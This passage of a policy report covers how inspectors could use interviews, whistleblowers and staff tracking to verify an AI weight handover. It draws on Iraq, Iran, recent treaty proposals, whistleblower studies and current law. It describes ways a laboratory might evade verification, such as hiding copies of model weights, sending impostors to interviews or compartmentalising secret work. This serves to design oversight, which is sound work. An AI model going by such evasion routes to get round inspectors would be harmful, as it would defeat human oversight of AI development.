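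| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

Iraq's government said the scientists feared that the inspectors would distort their words, according to IslamWeb's *Iraqi Scientists Refuse Solo Questioning*. Blix offered the Security Council another explanation in January, saying that interviewees might want evidence that they had told the inspectors nothing their government would dislike.

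His explanation is convincing because a private interview endangered even a scientist who revealed nothing. After three hours alone with inspectors, he could not prove to the security service that he had kept quiet. A tape recording or an official witness would protect him but also stop him from saying anything useful. Reuters reported that UNMOVIC refused to accept taped interviews for this reason.

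An innocent scientist therefore had almost as much reason to refuse as a guilty one. Most of those who refused probably had no current weapons programme to hide, since the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles. But people who already believed that Iraq was cheating took the refusals as further proof.

The agreements UNMOVIC did obtain were not very reassuring. The first three scientists dropped their refusals just before Blix was due in Baghdad for talks, and seven of the ten who had accepted by 7 March did so in the final week, as the threat of war grew. This timing suggests that the government was deciding who would speak, and it could have chosen people who knew little or whom it trusted.

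The IAEA questioned 17 people. Most insisted on a recording, and only two spoke both privately and without a tape. Even so, the Iraq Inquiry records that the agency found most of the interviews significantly improved its understanding. The agency correctly found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. It already knew a good deal about the old programme from documents and earlier inspections, so it could check technical answers against this knowledge without relying on a confession.

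UNMOVIC most needed witnesses where there were no records. Iraq said it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991 but could not document this, and eventually supplied the names of people who had taken part. The inspectors left before interviewing them. If 20 people who had done the work gave matching details when questioned separately, and the remains at the site fitted their accounts, that would be strong evidence that Iraq had destroyed anthrax, though not proof that it had destroyed all of it.

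### Interviews abroad

Interviewing scientists outside Iraq was supposed to let them speak without fear. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that it was difficult to rule out undue influence on interviews inside the country and that he would soon request interviews abroad. None had taken place when the inspectors left eleven days later.

More time might not have been enough to get scientists out of Iraq. A scientist would have had to ask to leave or agree to go, and either would suggest that he intended to talk. He could take his wife and children, but a security service could still punish his parents, brothers or cousins. The CIA believed that the regime would kill the family Curveball had left in Iraq if it identified him. Blix also said that he would not abduct anyone or run an agency for defectors, so a scientist whose government told him to refuse would have stayed in Iraq.

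People whom a government sends abroad for an interview and expects back are less free to speak than a defector like Pasechnik, who never had to return. In an AI handover, the nearest equivalent to defectors would be former employees who already live in another country. The inspectorate could question them without asking the laboratory for access.

### Chemical inspections and the Iranian physicist

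The Security Council imposed Resolution 1441 on a single defeated country under threat of invasion, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to what states will accept for themselves. Its verification annex lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit, but with representatives of the inspected state in the room. The inspectors may ask only for information they need for the inspection. The state can object to a question as irrelevant, and if the lead inspector insists, the inspectors submit the question in writing and the state replies. A state that refuses an interview or an answer can have its explanation included in the inspection report.

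No sensible employee would confess to a violation in these conditions. Inspectors can still ask what a pipe is for or when a production line last ran, and check the answer against logbooks, samples and colleagues' accounts. If an official keeps interrupting, inspectors also learn which subjects are sensitive. The right to interview staff is therefore more useful for exposing careless cover stories than for hearing from willing informants.

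In Iran, the IAEA was unable to interview the person it most wanted to question, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and military officer. It asked to see him about a research centre he had run, but Iran refused, and the Security Council recorded the refusal when it imposed sanctions on him in March 2007. In 2011 the agency named him as the head of Iran's earlier work related to nuclear weapons. It closed its investigation in December 2015 without interviewing him, but concluded from other evidence that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003.

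The International Atomic Energy Agency knew exactly whom to question in Iran but had no way to compel an interview. Refusing brought Iran few additional consequences, since it was already under sanctions for other reasons. Iran could also argue that contact with inspectors would endanger its scientists, and assassins did kill the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. An agreement on AI could discourage refusal by stating the consequences in advance, for instance that the inspectorate may search the interviewee's workplace.

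### What the known cases leave out

Pasechnik, Vanunu and Kamel are known because they talked, so their cases cannot show how often insiders expose hidden programmes. The list of famous defectors would be the same if insiders had exposed three programmes out of four or three out of forty. Estimating the rate would also require a count of the programmes that nobody exposed, and many of these may still be secret.

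The list also omits some people who talked. The Federation of American Scientists mentions other defectors from the Soviet programme whose identities remain undisclosed, and intelligence agencies have good reasons not to reveal who helped them. The known cases may therefore understate how often insiders inform, and they can't be used to estimate how often insiders stay silent.

A fairer sample would consist of programmes that came to light for some other reason, such as a confession or the fall of a government. One could then check whether an insider had already exposed them. No insider had publicly revealed South Africa's six nuclear weapons before the country announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled them. Iraq hid its biological weapons for four years while inspectors were working in the country, and import records first undermined its story. The Haganah's workshops in Palestine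 also stayed secret, whereas informants repeatedly exposed German rearmament under the Weimar Republic. These cases are too few and too haphazardly chosen to give a rate, but they show that sizeable groups can keep a secret for years.

Each of the three genuine informants revealed mainly how large a programme was, after outsiders had begun to suspect that it existed. The programmes had factories and many employees, and they ran for years, which gave potential informants time to become disillusioned and collect evidence. A copy of model weights made just before a handover would have none of these features.

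The closest comparison in these cases is the two missile launchers Kamel mentioned. He had run Iraq's weapons industry, yet he knew only that the Special Guards had the launchers and kept moving them. He named two men who would know more, one of them Saddam's son Qusay, but could not tell the inspectors where to look.

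## Whistleblowers, interviews and staff tracking in proposals for AI agreements since 2024

Several proposals since 2024 would give insiders a formal role in checking compliance with AI agreements. All combine insiders with technical checks such as chip counts and power meters, but they differ in how much help they need from the state under suspicion. In the commentary to one of these proposals, a draft treaty on superintelligence, Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's inspection system protects an informant whose own government retaliates.

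### Informants as a tool one state can use alone

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, and sort them by the cooperation each requires. Five, which they call national technical means, need no permission from the suspected state: whistleblowers, satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The term comes from arms control, where it usually refers to satellites and other sensors. Three other methods need access to sites, and the last two need special features in the chips.

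On this view, a government could start inviting informants immediately, whether or not its rivals agreed. It would offer anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and money for verified information, and it would arrange with other countries to protect people who report across borders. It would also invite reports from contractors and local residents, since someone who lives opposite a warehouse with more cooling units than a warehouse needs may be easier to reach than anyone who works inside it.

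However, a government has little power to protect a job in another country. If an engineer tells a foreign government about a hidden data centre, only her own government can stop her employer from dismissing her, and that government may be hiding the data centre itself. The regular face-to-face meetings that Wasil and colleagues suggest also need the host state's consent. The only parts of the scheme that a government can carry out alone are offering money, asylum and a secure means of contact, much as intelligence services already do.

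Wasil and colleagues put interviews in a different category, inspections of AI developers. Inspectors would review code and ask key staff about security concerns, preparing some questions and improvising others. A developer could evade inspections by hiding code or moving the work to an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. It could evade whistleblowers by keeping the project secret and small.

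They also recognise that informants may be biased, mistaken or badly placed to know, and that many will fear retaliation. They would therefore use reports largely to direct other checks. A tip might prompt an inspection or explain an odd payment in financial records. They do not say what governments should do after confirming a violation.

Scher and Thiergart assume a harder opponent, a well-resourced government trying to subvert the agreement. They wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They still consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective against such a government, and applicable to many kinds of claim. They estimate that both could be ready within a year, whereas most of the methods they review need years of research. Whistleblowers would receive guarantees such as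 asylum, and reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. Inspectors would hold interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of safety.

Opening an office and hiring interviewers within a year is plausible, but setting up the surveillance-proof channel looks harder. If the security service controls the phone, a messaging app has the same weakness as Melman's test letters. Neutral places for interviews were also the part that failed in Iraq. Scher and Thiergart cite strong precedent for both methods, but the best-known whistleblower programmes, such as the American one for securities fraud, serve a government that wants to hear about the violation.

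### Meetings that everyone has to attend

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Any of the three could in principle help with all four things an inspectorate needs to know: whether a laboratory's account of its models is true, whether the models comply with the rules, whether undeclared work is running in its known data centres, and whether it has hidden data centres.

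Unlike Wasil and colleagues, they want the inspected party to take part. They argue that a state may regard a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate, in a way that it would never regard espionage, and may therefore let its employees talk to inspectors in private. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The inspectorate secures a building near the laboratory. Ordinary tools for private communication online do not protect someone who is on camera or whose computer has a hidden backdoor.
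2. The laboratory regularly sends relevant employees there. All visits last the same time, so an informant does not stand out by staying longer.
3. Each employee reads what the laboratory has declared about their own work, such as its training code or how it divided computing power among projects. A representative of each side sits in the room, but neither can see the screen.
4. The inspectorate does not read these files. It takes only a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from them, to confirm that they match the declarations it received elsewhere.
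5. The employee tells the inspectorate about anything that is wrong, within limits that both sides have agreed.

Having staff read the declarations is the most useful idea here, because it helps people who know only a fragment of what happened. An engineer who has never heard of a secret project may still notice that a training run she worked on is missing, or that the chips her team used are listed under another team's name. Melman wanted to tell citizens what a violation looks like, whereas here staff need only judge whether a description of their own work is accurate. Reading the declarations does little to expose an extra copy of the weights, since a declaration that omits the copy looks correct to anyone who doesn't know about it.

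The laboratory could send the wrong people. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing its staff list with publications and social media, testing whether the people it sends have the knowledge their jobs require, and checking that the number of staff is plausible. Each impostor would also be another person who could reveal the deception. Some suppliers have too many staff to send everyone. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, for example, each employ around 100,000 people. But some specialisms are small enough to cover almost completely. Academics interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimate that there are 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States and at least 200 in Europe. A violator would probably need such people to defeat monitoring devices built into chips.

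Visits of equal length hide who spoke, but what an informant says can still identify them. If 300 employees visit in a month and inspectors then go straight to a storage room that only four people know about, the laboratory has at most four suspects.

Protecting the laboratory's trade secrets could also expose employees who talk to inspectors. The two sides would agree in advance what inspectors may ask, so that the laboratory could learn from its staff if inspectors were pressing them for trade secrets. This gives the laboratory a legitimate reason to question employees after every visit, and those conversations could reveal who had reported something. An agreement could reduce the risk by sending complaints about inspectors to a third party.

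Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only after someone has independently confirmed the information. They say better lie detectors could make interviews more reliable, but do not recommend developing them, because they could be abused.

They also give the fullest account of what should happen when evidence is ambiguous. The inspectorate would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission. It could next investigate the suspicious site or group more intensively, and then ask to see more of the laboratory's private information, up to and including its code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the laboratory switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. Partial penalties would discourage a violator from splitting one large breach into several ambiguous ones.

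Baker and colleagues are unsure whether any of these incentives would overcome a determined effort to compartmentalise work and select loyal staff. Their proposals also concern the use of thousands of chips for several months. They think checks that rely on people are unlikely to be robust for small-scale use of a frontier model, because it requires so few people. A laboratory that kept its weights after a handover could run them on a small scale.

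There may also be fewer potential informants as AI systems take over more engineering. One suggestion is that an agreement could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator would then need somebody to remove this training or leave it out, and that person could become an informant too.

### What the MIRI draft treaty asks of people

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, is the most detailed of these texts. It would ban large training runs, restrict research leading towards superintelligence and bring most AI chips under monitoring. The United States and China would initially form an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of an inspectorate.

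Article V is the first to give people a role. States would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to move them into monitored facilities. Whistleblowers would be protected throughout. Protecting them during this period is sensible because Melman's evasion team found that a violator does best by hiding things while an agreement is coming into force.

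Article IX deals with researchers. Each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with people working near the restricted fields and penalises those who break the rules. For international checks, the article lists three options:

- American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in adjacent areas.
- The technical body monitors where these people are employed.
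- American and Chinese auditors work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories.

A researcher's home state may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. This could protect a Chinese researcher from pressure by American officials, or the reverse, but it would also mean that a representative of the suspected government is present at the interviews, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

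To show why tracking might be manageable, the commentary cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a giant computing budget. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. The Center offered jobs as well as oversight, which gave scientists a reason to stay in contact that a register alone would not provide.

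Article X protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk. States would have to prevent dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, visa cancellation and violence, and non-disclosure agreements could not block a report. Retaliating against an informant or revealing their identity without authorisation would violate the treaty. Member states would offer asylum, travel documents and secure transit.

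The article is much more detailed than Clark and Sohn's clause, but it creates a right to report, not a duty. It provides for incentives but doesn't specify them. Scher and colleagues say in the commentary that states could pay informants, but that this might look like paying citizens to defect.

Credible information could lead to a challenge inspection. The accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and until they arrived, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. The accused and requesting states would both have to approve the inspection team, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. Article XII allows military action as a last resort, so a convincing false report could have consequences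 as serious as Curveball's.

Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory and, apparently, a finding that it had mistreated an informant. An American who exposed a secret American programme would have strong formal rights, but could not enforce them against the American government without its agreement.

The other weakness is that, under Article X, the technical body must protect informants' identities but also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The draft does not explain how to reconcile these rules. Even if the technical body removed the informant's name, a report about a Chinese laboratory would reach the Chinese government, which might work out who wrote it. Informants in either country might therefore be safer reporting directly to the other government. The draft permits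 this, but their own authorities would probably see it as spying. Exempting informants' reports from the sharing rule would help.

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues rate methods for finding hidden chips. For international checks, they rate whistleblowers as very useful and interviews as only somewhat useful, because whistleblowers can tell foreign inspectors things they could not otherwise learn, while international interviews would mostly be spot checks. For a government searching its own territory, they rate whistleblowers as somewhat useful and interviews as very useful, except for the smallest groups of chips, where they rate interviews as only somewhat useful too.

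Whistleblowers are rated the same for 16 chips as for 100,000, which seems too generous for the smaller number. Hundreds of people would help build and supply a site with 100,000 chips, but one person could hide 16. Scher and colleagues expect informants to come forward partly because states would adopt such a treaty only if concern about AI were widespread. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue some kinds of prohibited work.

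Article XV, on withdrawal, is the closest the draft comes to a handover. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and help others to certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. This includes disabling its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or transferring them to council-approved control. The article does not mention staff or copies of weights. Interviews under Article IX could presumably continue during the notice period. They would be especially valuable then, because inspectors would lose the right to hold them once the state left.

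### How the proposals compare

| Proposal and channel | Compulsion | Who receives the information | Protection for the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues: whistleblowers | Voluntary | A government, acting alone if necessary | Anonymous channels, legal support, job protection |
| Wasil and colleagues: interviews at developers | The state must grant access | International inspectors | Inspectors may receive only limited access, which mainly protects the developer |
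| Scher and Thiergart: whistleblowers and interviews | Reporting is voluntary | International inspectors, for interviews | Asylum, channels that resist surveillance, neutral places |
| Baker and colleagues: regular visits | Attendance is required, disclosure is voluntary | A government body or third party | Everyone attends for the same time, in a secured building |
| Scher and colleagues: whistleblowers | Voluntary | The technical body or any member state | Ban on retaliation, asylum, cover for relatives |
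| Scher and colleagues: interviews and employment monitoring | States must assist; whether a researcher may refuse is left open | American and Chinese officials, through the technical body | Home state may oversee interviews; reports keep sensitive details confidential where possible |

All these whistleblower schemes invite people to report, whereas Melman, Bohn and Rotblat wanted to require them to. Voluntary reporting is easier to defend in an open society, but it relies heavily on individual courage in a closed one. The unilateral scheme depends on citizens secretly contacting a foreign power. Asylum helps those who can leave with their families. The visits that Baker and colleagues propose avoid the need for secret contact, but only if the government lets its engineers sit in a room it does not control. Harack and colleagues' warning that the inspected party has considerable power over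 who is available applies most strongly here.

Compulsory visits still have an advantage in a closed state, because inspectors can observe a refusal. If a government agrees to send 400 named engineers and 60 never appear, inspectors have found a breach of procedure even if nobody talks. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat such a failure to cooperate as a sign of a real violation. Doing so too readily is risky, since scientists in Iraq had reasons to refuse even when there was nothing to hide. An engineer's absence is therefore a good reason to inspect a workplace, but a much weaker reason to punish anyone.

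If cooperation fails completely, Baker and colleagues fall back on national intelligence, which does not need the permission of the state being watched. Weaker states could rely on stronger ones, with the United States and China watching each other. That may satisfy the two powers, but other countries would have little way to check what either told them.

### Interviewing Larkfield's staff

These designs mostly assume an inspectorate that watches a continuing industry. Many insiders scatter after a handover, so the order of interviews matters more. The visits in Baker and colleagues' scheme are for current employees. The interviews in the MIRI draft would reach former researchers, but not necessarily the storage engineers and security staff who know most about copies. An inspectorate at Larkfield, the invented laboratory, would need to combine the visits with the interviews.

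It should be separate from the custodian. Nine hundred of Larkfield's staff are about to work for the custodian, and someone who helped hide a copy may not want to confess to a new employer.

Before any interviews, the inspectorate would need a list of Larkfield's staff from before negotiations began, perhaps 18 months earlier, including contractors and people who have since left. Otherwise Larkfield could move a secret team off its payroll before signing. The inspectorate would also need to obtain access logs, purchase records and door records before staff knew what it would ask, so that it could compare their answers with records Larkfield had not had time to alter.

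| Order | People | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 2,000 staff | The month before the transfer | A short meeting with fixed questions and a chance to report |
| 2 | The 30 people who can copy the weights, and the 100 security staff | The same month, over two or three days | Establish where copies went and who could alter the logs |
| 3 | The 300 who are leaving | Before their last day, and again six months later | Record what they know before they scatter |
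| 4 | The 900 who transfer | One to three months after the transfer | Identify what is missing from the delivery |
| 5 | The 50 directors and their office staff | After the main interviews | Obtain signed statements and explanations of discrepancies |
| 6 | The 800 who stay | A random fifth every six months | Look for new research, purchases or unexplained absences |

Some people would fall into several groups. Ten interviewers, each holding ten half-hour meetings a day, would need only 20 working days to finish. Anyone with more to say could arrange a second meeting elsewhere, so that no meeting had to run over.

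**Departing staff.** On their last day, these 300 people may still want a reference or a final payment from Larkfield. Six months later they have less to lose, which is why a second interview is worthwhile. Inspectors could begin with questions that sound routine:

- Which models did you work on, and what did people call them internally?
- Where did your team store finished weights and backups?
- Who has left your team since the start of the staff list, and where did they go?
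- Who took over your work?
- Has anyone asked you to keep files, or to do similar work after the handover?

Inspectors hold the last question back until the end because it reveals what they suspect. They could also ask each specialist to name the ten colleagues they would most want if they had to train a frontier model again. If several people name someone missing from Larkfield's list of 140 specialists, the list is incomplete. The 30 departing specialists would then confirm who employs them every six months for a fixed period, perhaps two years.

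Transferred staff know what the custodian should have received, so each would go through the part of Larkfield's inventory that covers their own work and mark anything missing. This step is adapted from the reading of declarations in Baker and colleagues, but it omits the hidden screen because the custodian now has the files.

Suppose Larkfield omitted an experimental model from the inventory. If each of the 90 transferred specialists independently had a 5 per cent chance of remembering and mentioning it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 99 per cent. If only three of them had heard of it, and each independently had an even chance of mentioning it, the chance would be 87.5 per cent. Larkfield could lower the chance further by keeping all three on its staff. Inspectors should therefore compare the list of staff who stay with records of who worked on each project.

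**Cross-checks.** Inspectors can add up staff members' answers about computing power and compare the total with declared capacity. Suppose that Larkfield's two declared data centres could have supplied at most 100 million chip-hours in the past year, but 25 team leaders, asked separately, report using a total of 125 million. If the teams are of similar size and each leader is typically wrong by 20 per cent in either direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total should be wrong by only about 4 per cent, so forgetfulness would not explain the gap.

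Larkfield may have rented extra chips, in which case finance staff should be able to produce the invoices. Or the leaders may all have quoted the allocation they were promised instead of what they used, and those errors would not cancel out across their answers. Usage logs could show whether this happened. If there are no invoices and the logs match the leaders' figures, the inspectorate has good reason to look for an undeclared data centre.

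Copying the weights would leave inspectors much less evidence to piece together. At ten gigabits a second, copying a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes, and colleagues may not notice. Inspectors could ask each of the 30 people with access to the weights about the normal backup procedure, recent exceptions and who was on duty on particular nights, then compare the answers with security staff's accounts and the door records. The inspectorate could also promise immunity to the first conspirator who reports the copying, as competition authorities do with cartels.

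If someone reported a hidden copy and inspectors went straight to it, they would expose the informant. They could instead visit five storage sites on the same day, including the one the informant named, and present the visits as part of a random check. But this takes time to arrange, and someone can move a portable drive in an hour. The inspectorate would have to choose between waiting, to protect the informant, and going at once and offering protection afterwards. It should explain that choice to informants before they say where the copy is.

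## Whether AI insiders speak: legal protection, rewards and the record so far

An inspectorate could interview all 2,000 people at Larkfield and still miss a hidden copy if the few who knew about it decided that speaking was too risky. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at how people in other industries made that decision, to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI companies. Baker also led the earlier proposal for regular staff visits to inspectors.

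### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and nearly three quarters are American. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press reports, and recorded up to 58 facts about it. They marked a point as unclear if the evidence for it was weak.

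Many of the results are ranges because some cases are unclear. For example, employers or others retaliated against 17 of the 30 whistleblowers, and three more cases are unclear. The rate is 57 per cent if none of those three suffered retaliation and 67 per cent if all three did. The ranges do not include sampling error, which is large with only 30 cases. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 39 to 73 per cent.

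| Feature of the case | Yes | Unclear | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motive | 26 | 4 | 87–100% |
| Grudge | 10 | 9 | 33–63% |
| Financial motive | 8 | 0 | 27% |
| Deterred by social pressure | 14 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Deterred by fear of retaliation | 13 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Deterred by doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Deterred by legal consequences | 5 | 13 | 17–60% |
| Suffered retaliation | 17 | 3 | 57–67% |
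| Career harmed | 13 | 4 | 43–57% |

The typical whistleblower was about 45, well educated and doing well in a large organisation. At least 90 per cent were insiders, and about four in five of these were mid-level employees or executives. The figure for moral motives looks suspiciously high, since whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as altruistic. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study of 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies. These people stood to receive 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered, but still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. If conscience matters this much, staff who thought a handover unjust might stay silent however large the reward.

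Half of the whistleblowers first told somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went to an outside party. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick enough to catch a fraud that continues for years, and four fifths of the cases involved continuing wrongdoing. But a laboratory could hide a copy of its weights and destroy the evidence in much less than a year.

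Only four of the 30 (13 per cent) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. Beri and Baker think the share is low mostly because of how they chose the cases, since an anonymous whistleblower is less likely to become famous. They add that many of the whistleblowers were highly distressed, which may have affected their decisions.

The most common forms of retaliation were harassment (27 to 37 per cent of all cases) and unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). Four people, three of them at private companies, received death threats. Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17 to 30 per cent of the whistleblowers and made little difference to roughly a third. Their fame may have exaggerated both the harm and the benefit.

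Like the list of famous defectors, the sample includes only people who spoke successfully, so the figures for deterrents describe only those who overcame them. Beri and Baker also looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish. Their data therefore cannot be used to estimate the probability of reporting, on which Melman's argument depended.

### Advice for an AI whistleblower office

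Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. The office should pay informants a large share of any penalty, and penalties should exceed what a company gains by breaking the rules. Employers should be forbidden to retaliate, and ideally regulators would check for retaliation before anyone complains. Informants who face threats of violence should get witness protection. People should be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and the office should have good cybersecurity.

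Other recommendations are to give the office enough staff and money to process reports properly, and to publicise its work through press releases and compulsory training. Endorsements from officials and industry leaders could help people trust it. The office could also have a separate advice service for people who are distressed or unsure whether they have seen a violation. Beri and Baker also suggest giving foreign informants S visas, which the United States reserves for people who help its criminal investigations.

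The case studies are good evidence that retaliation is common and that people doubt anyone will act on their reports. They give less support to the advice about anonymity and money, which rests mainly on reasoning and other research, because few of the 30 sought anonymity or had a chance of being paid.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the law covers a report of danger only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers reports of breaches of its transparency rules.

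Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed the group of whistleblowers it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law now covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and leaves out contractors. It would probably not cover a storage engineer at Larkfield who had seen someone copy the weights.

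The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. A general whistleblower directive from 2019 provides legal protection, and the AI Act scheduled that protection to cover breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, but it leaves national rules on classified information unchanged. It also protects people who report to EU bodies, so an engineer in France can already go to an authority above her own government. But these rules would apply to a hidden copy only if keeping it broke EU law.

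The United States has no federal law of this kind. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create one. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it that May. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and damages. No contract could waive these rights.

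If Congress wrote a handover agreement into federal law, reporting a hidden copy would fall under the bill's first category. Otherwise the informant would have to rely on the second, which is weaker. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that an employer could claim almost any response, however cosmetic, was appropriate. They work for two non-profits that want Congress to pass a stronger version of the bill.

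The bill had not become law by early December 2026, as far as the public record shows. In June its lead sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the defence bill had passed the full House but only a committee of the Senate, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A separate House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, also has a section on whistleblowers. But in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

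A new Congress with a Democratic majority takes over in January 2027 (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce this one.

| | California's SB 53 | EU channel and directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Channel open; protection scheduled from August 2026 | Not passed |
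| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Classified work | No special provision | National secrecy rules still apply | No special provision |
| Reports to a foreign or international body | Not covered | EU bodies only | Not mentioned |

The last row matters most for a handover between countries. The American bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, Congress and managers, and protects only "lawful" acts. It would probably not protect an American engineer who took evidence to an international inspectorate. If the government had classified the work, it could also prosecute her, much as Germany prosecuted journalists who exposed secret rearmament. Intelligence staff and their contractors can report classified wrongdoing to inspectors general and congressional committees, but these are part of the government that may be hiding the programme.

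A treaty could promise protection, as the MIRI draft does, but each country would have to change its own secrecy and employment laws to deliver it. Those laws would need careful wording. Gitau and colleagues note that the US Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under a 2002 law protecting people who report corporate fraud. Many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company, and Congress had to amend the law. At a laboratory like Larkfield, a similar gap could leave electricians, chip suppliers and staff of a data-centre company unprotected.

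The bill has this kind of gap for outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues explain that these evaluators often test a laboratory's models under a partnership, without being its employees or contractors, so the bill would not protect them from the laboratory if they found that it had misreported results. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, as well as foreign staff whose right to live in the United States depends on their employer and people who go public after official channels have failed.

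### OpenAI's exit agreements and the move to anonymous leaks

In the best-known attempt to silence AI insiders, OpenAI used departing employees' vested equity to press them to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues record that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity, and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms.

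That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. MeriTalk reports that Senator Grassley's office considers non-disclosure agreements common at AI companies.

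The episode is encouraging because one person's refusal helped to free many others. But nobody knows how many people had already signed such an agreement and said nothing, because those cases attract no press coverage. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement, but this does not help an employee who believes it is binding. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the law to prohibit employers from using such terms to discourage reports, as American securities regulation already does.

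OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven leading AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) was still campaigning in July 2026 for companies to publish theirs. Outsiders can read a published policy to check which channels exist and whom staff may contact. An unpublished policy may be just as good, but an inspectorate would have to ask to see it, and a former employee may no longer have a copy.

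Insiders at AI companies now often go to journalists anonymously. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which it classed as related to AI safety. AIWI says this is more than all the named cases it has documented over nearly a decade. The classification is generous, since the 16 include stories about contracts, finances and staff departures. Still, they suggest that the 13 per cent in Beri and Baker's sample is a poor guide to how AI insiders behave.

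Some of these leaks contained the kind of information a handover inspectorate would want:

- Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had cut safety tests from months to days and tested earlier versions of models than those it released.
- Engineers at Meta said that the company had submitted a specially optimised model to a benchmark, not the one available to the public.
- Three people involved in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, said that it had completed no data-centre deals six months after its announcement.

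In each case, insiders contradicted or corrected a company's public account of its models or computers, much as Larkfield's staff might contradict its declarations. But many people knew what these insiders revealed, and none of the 16 cases involved a hidden copy of model weights.

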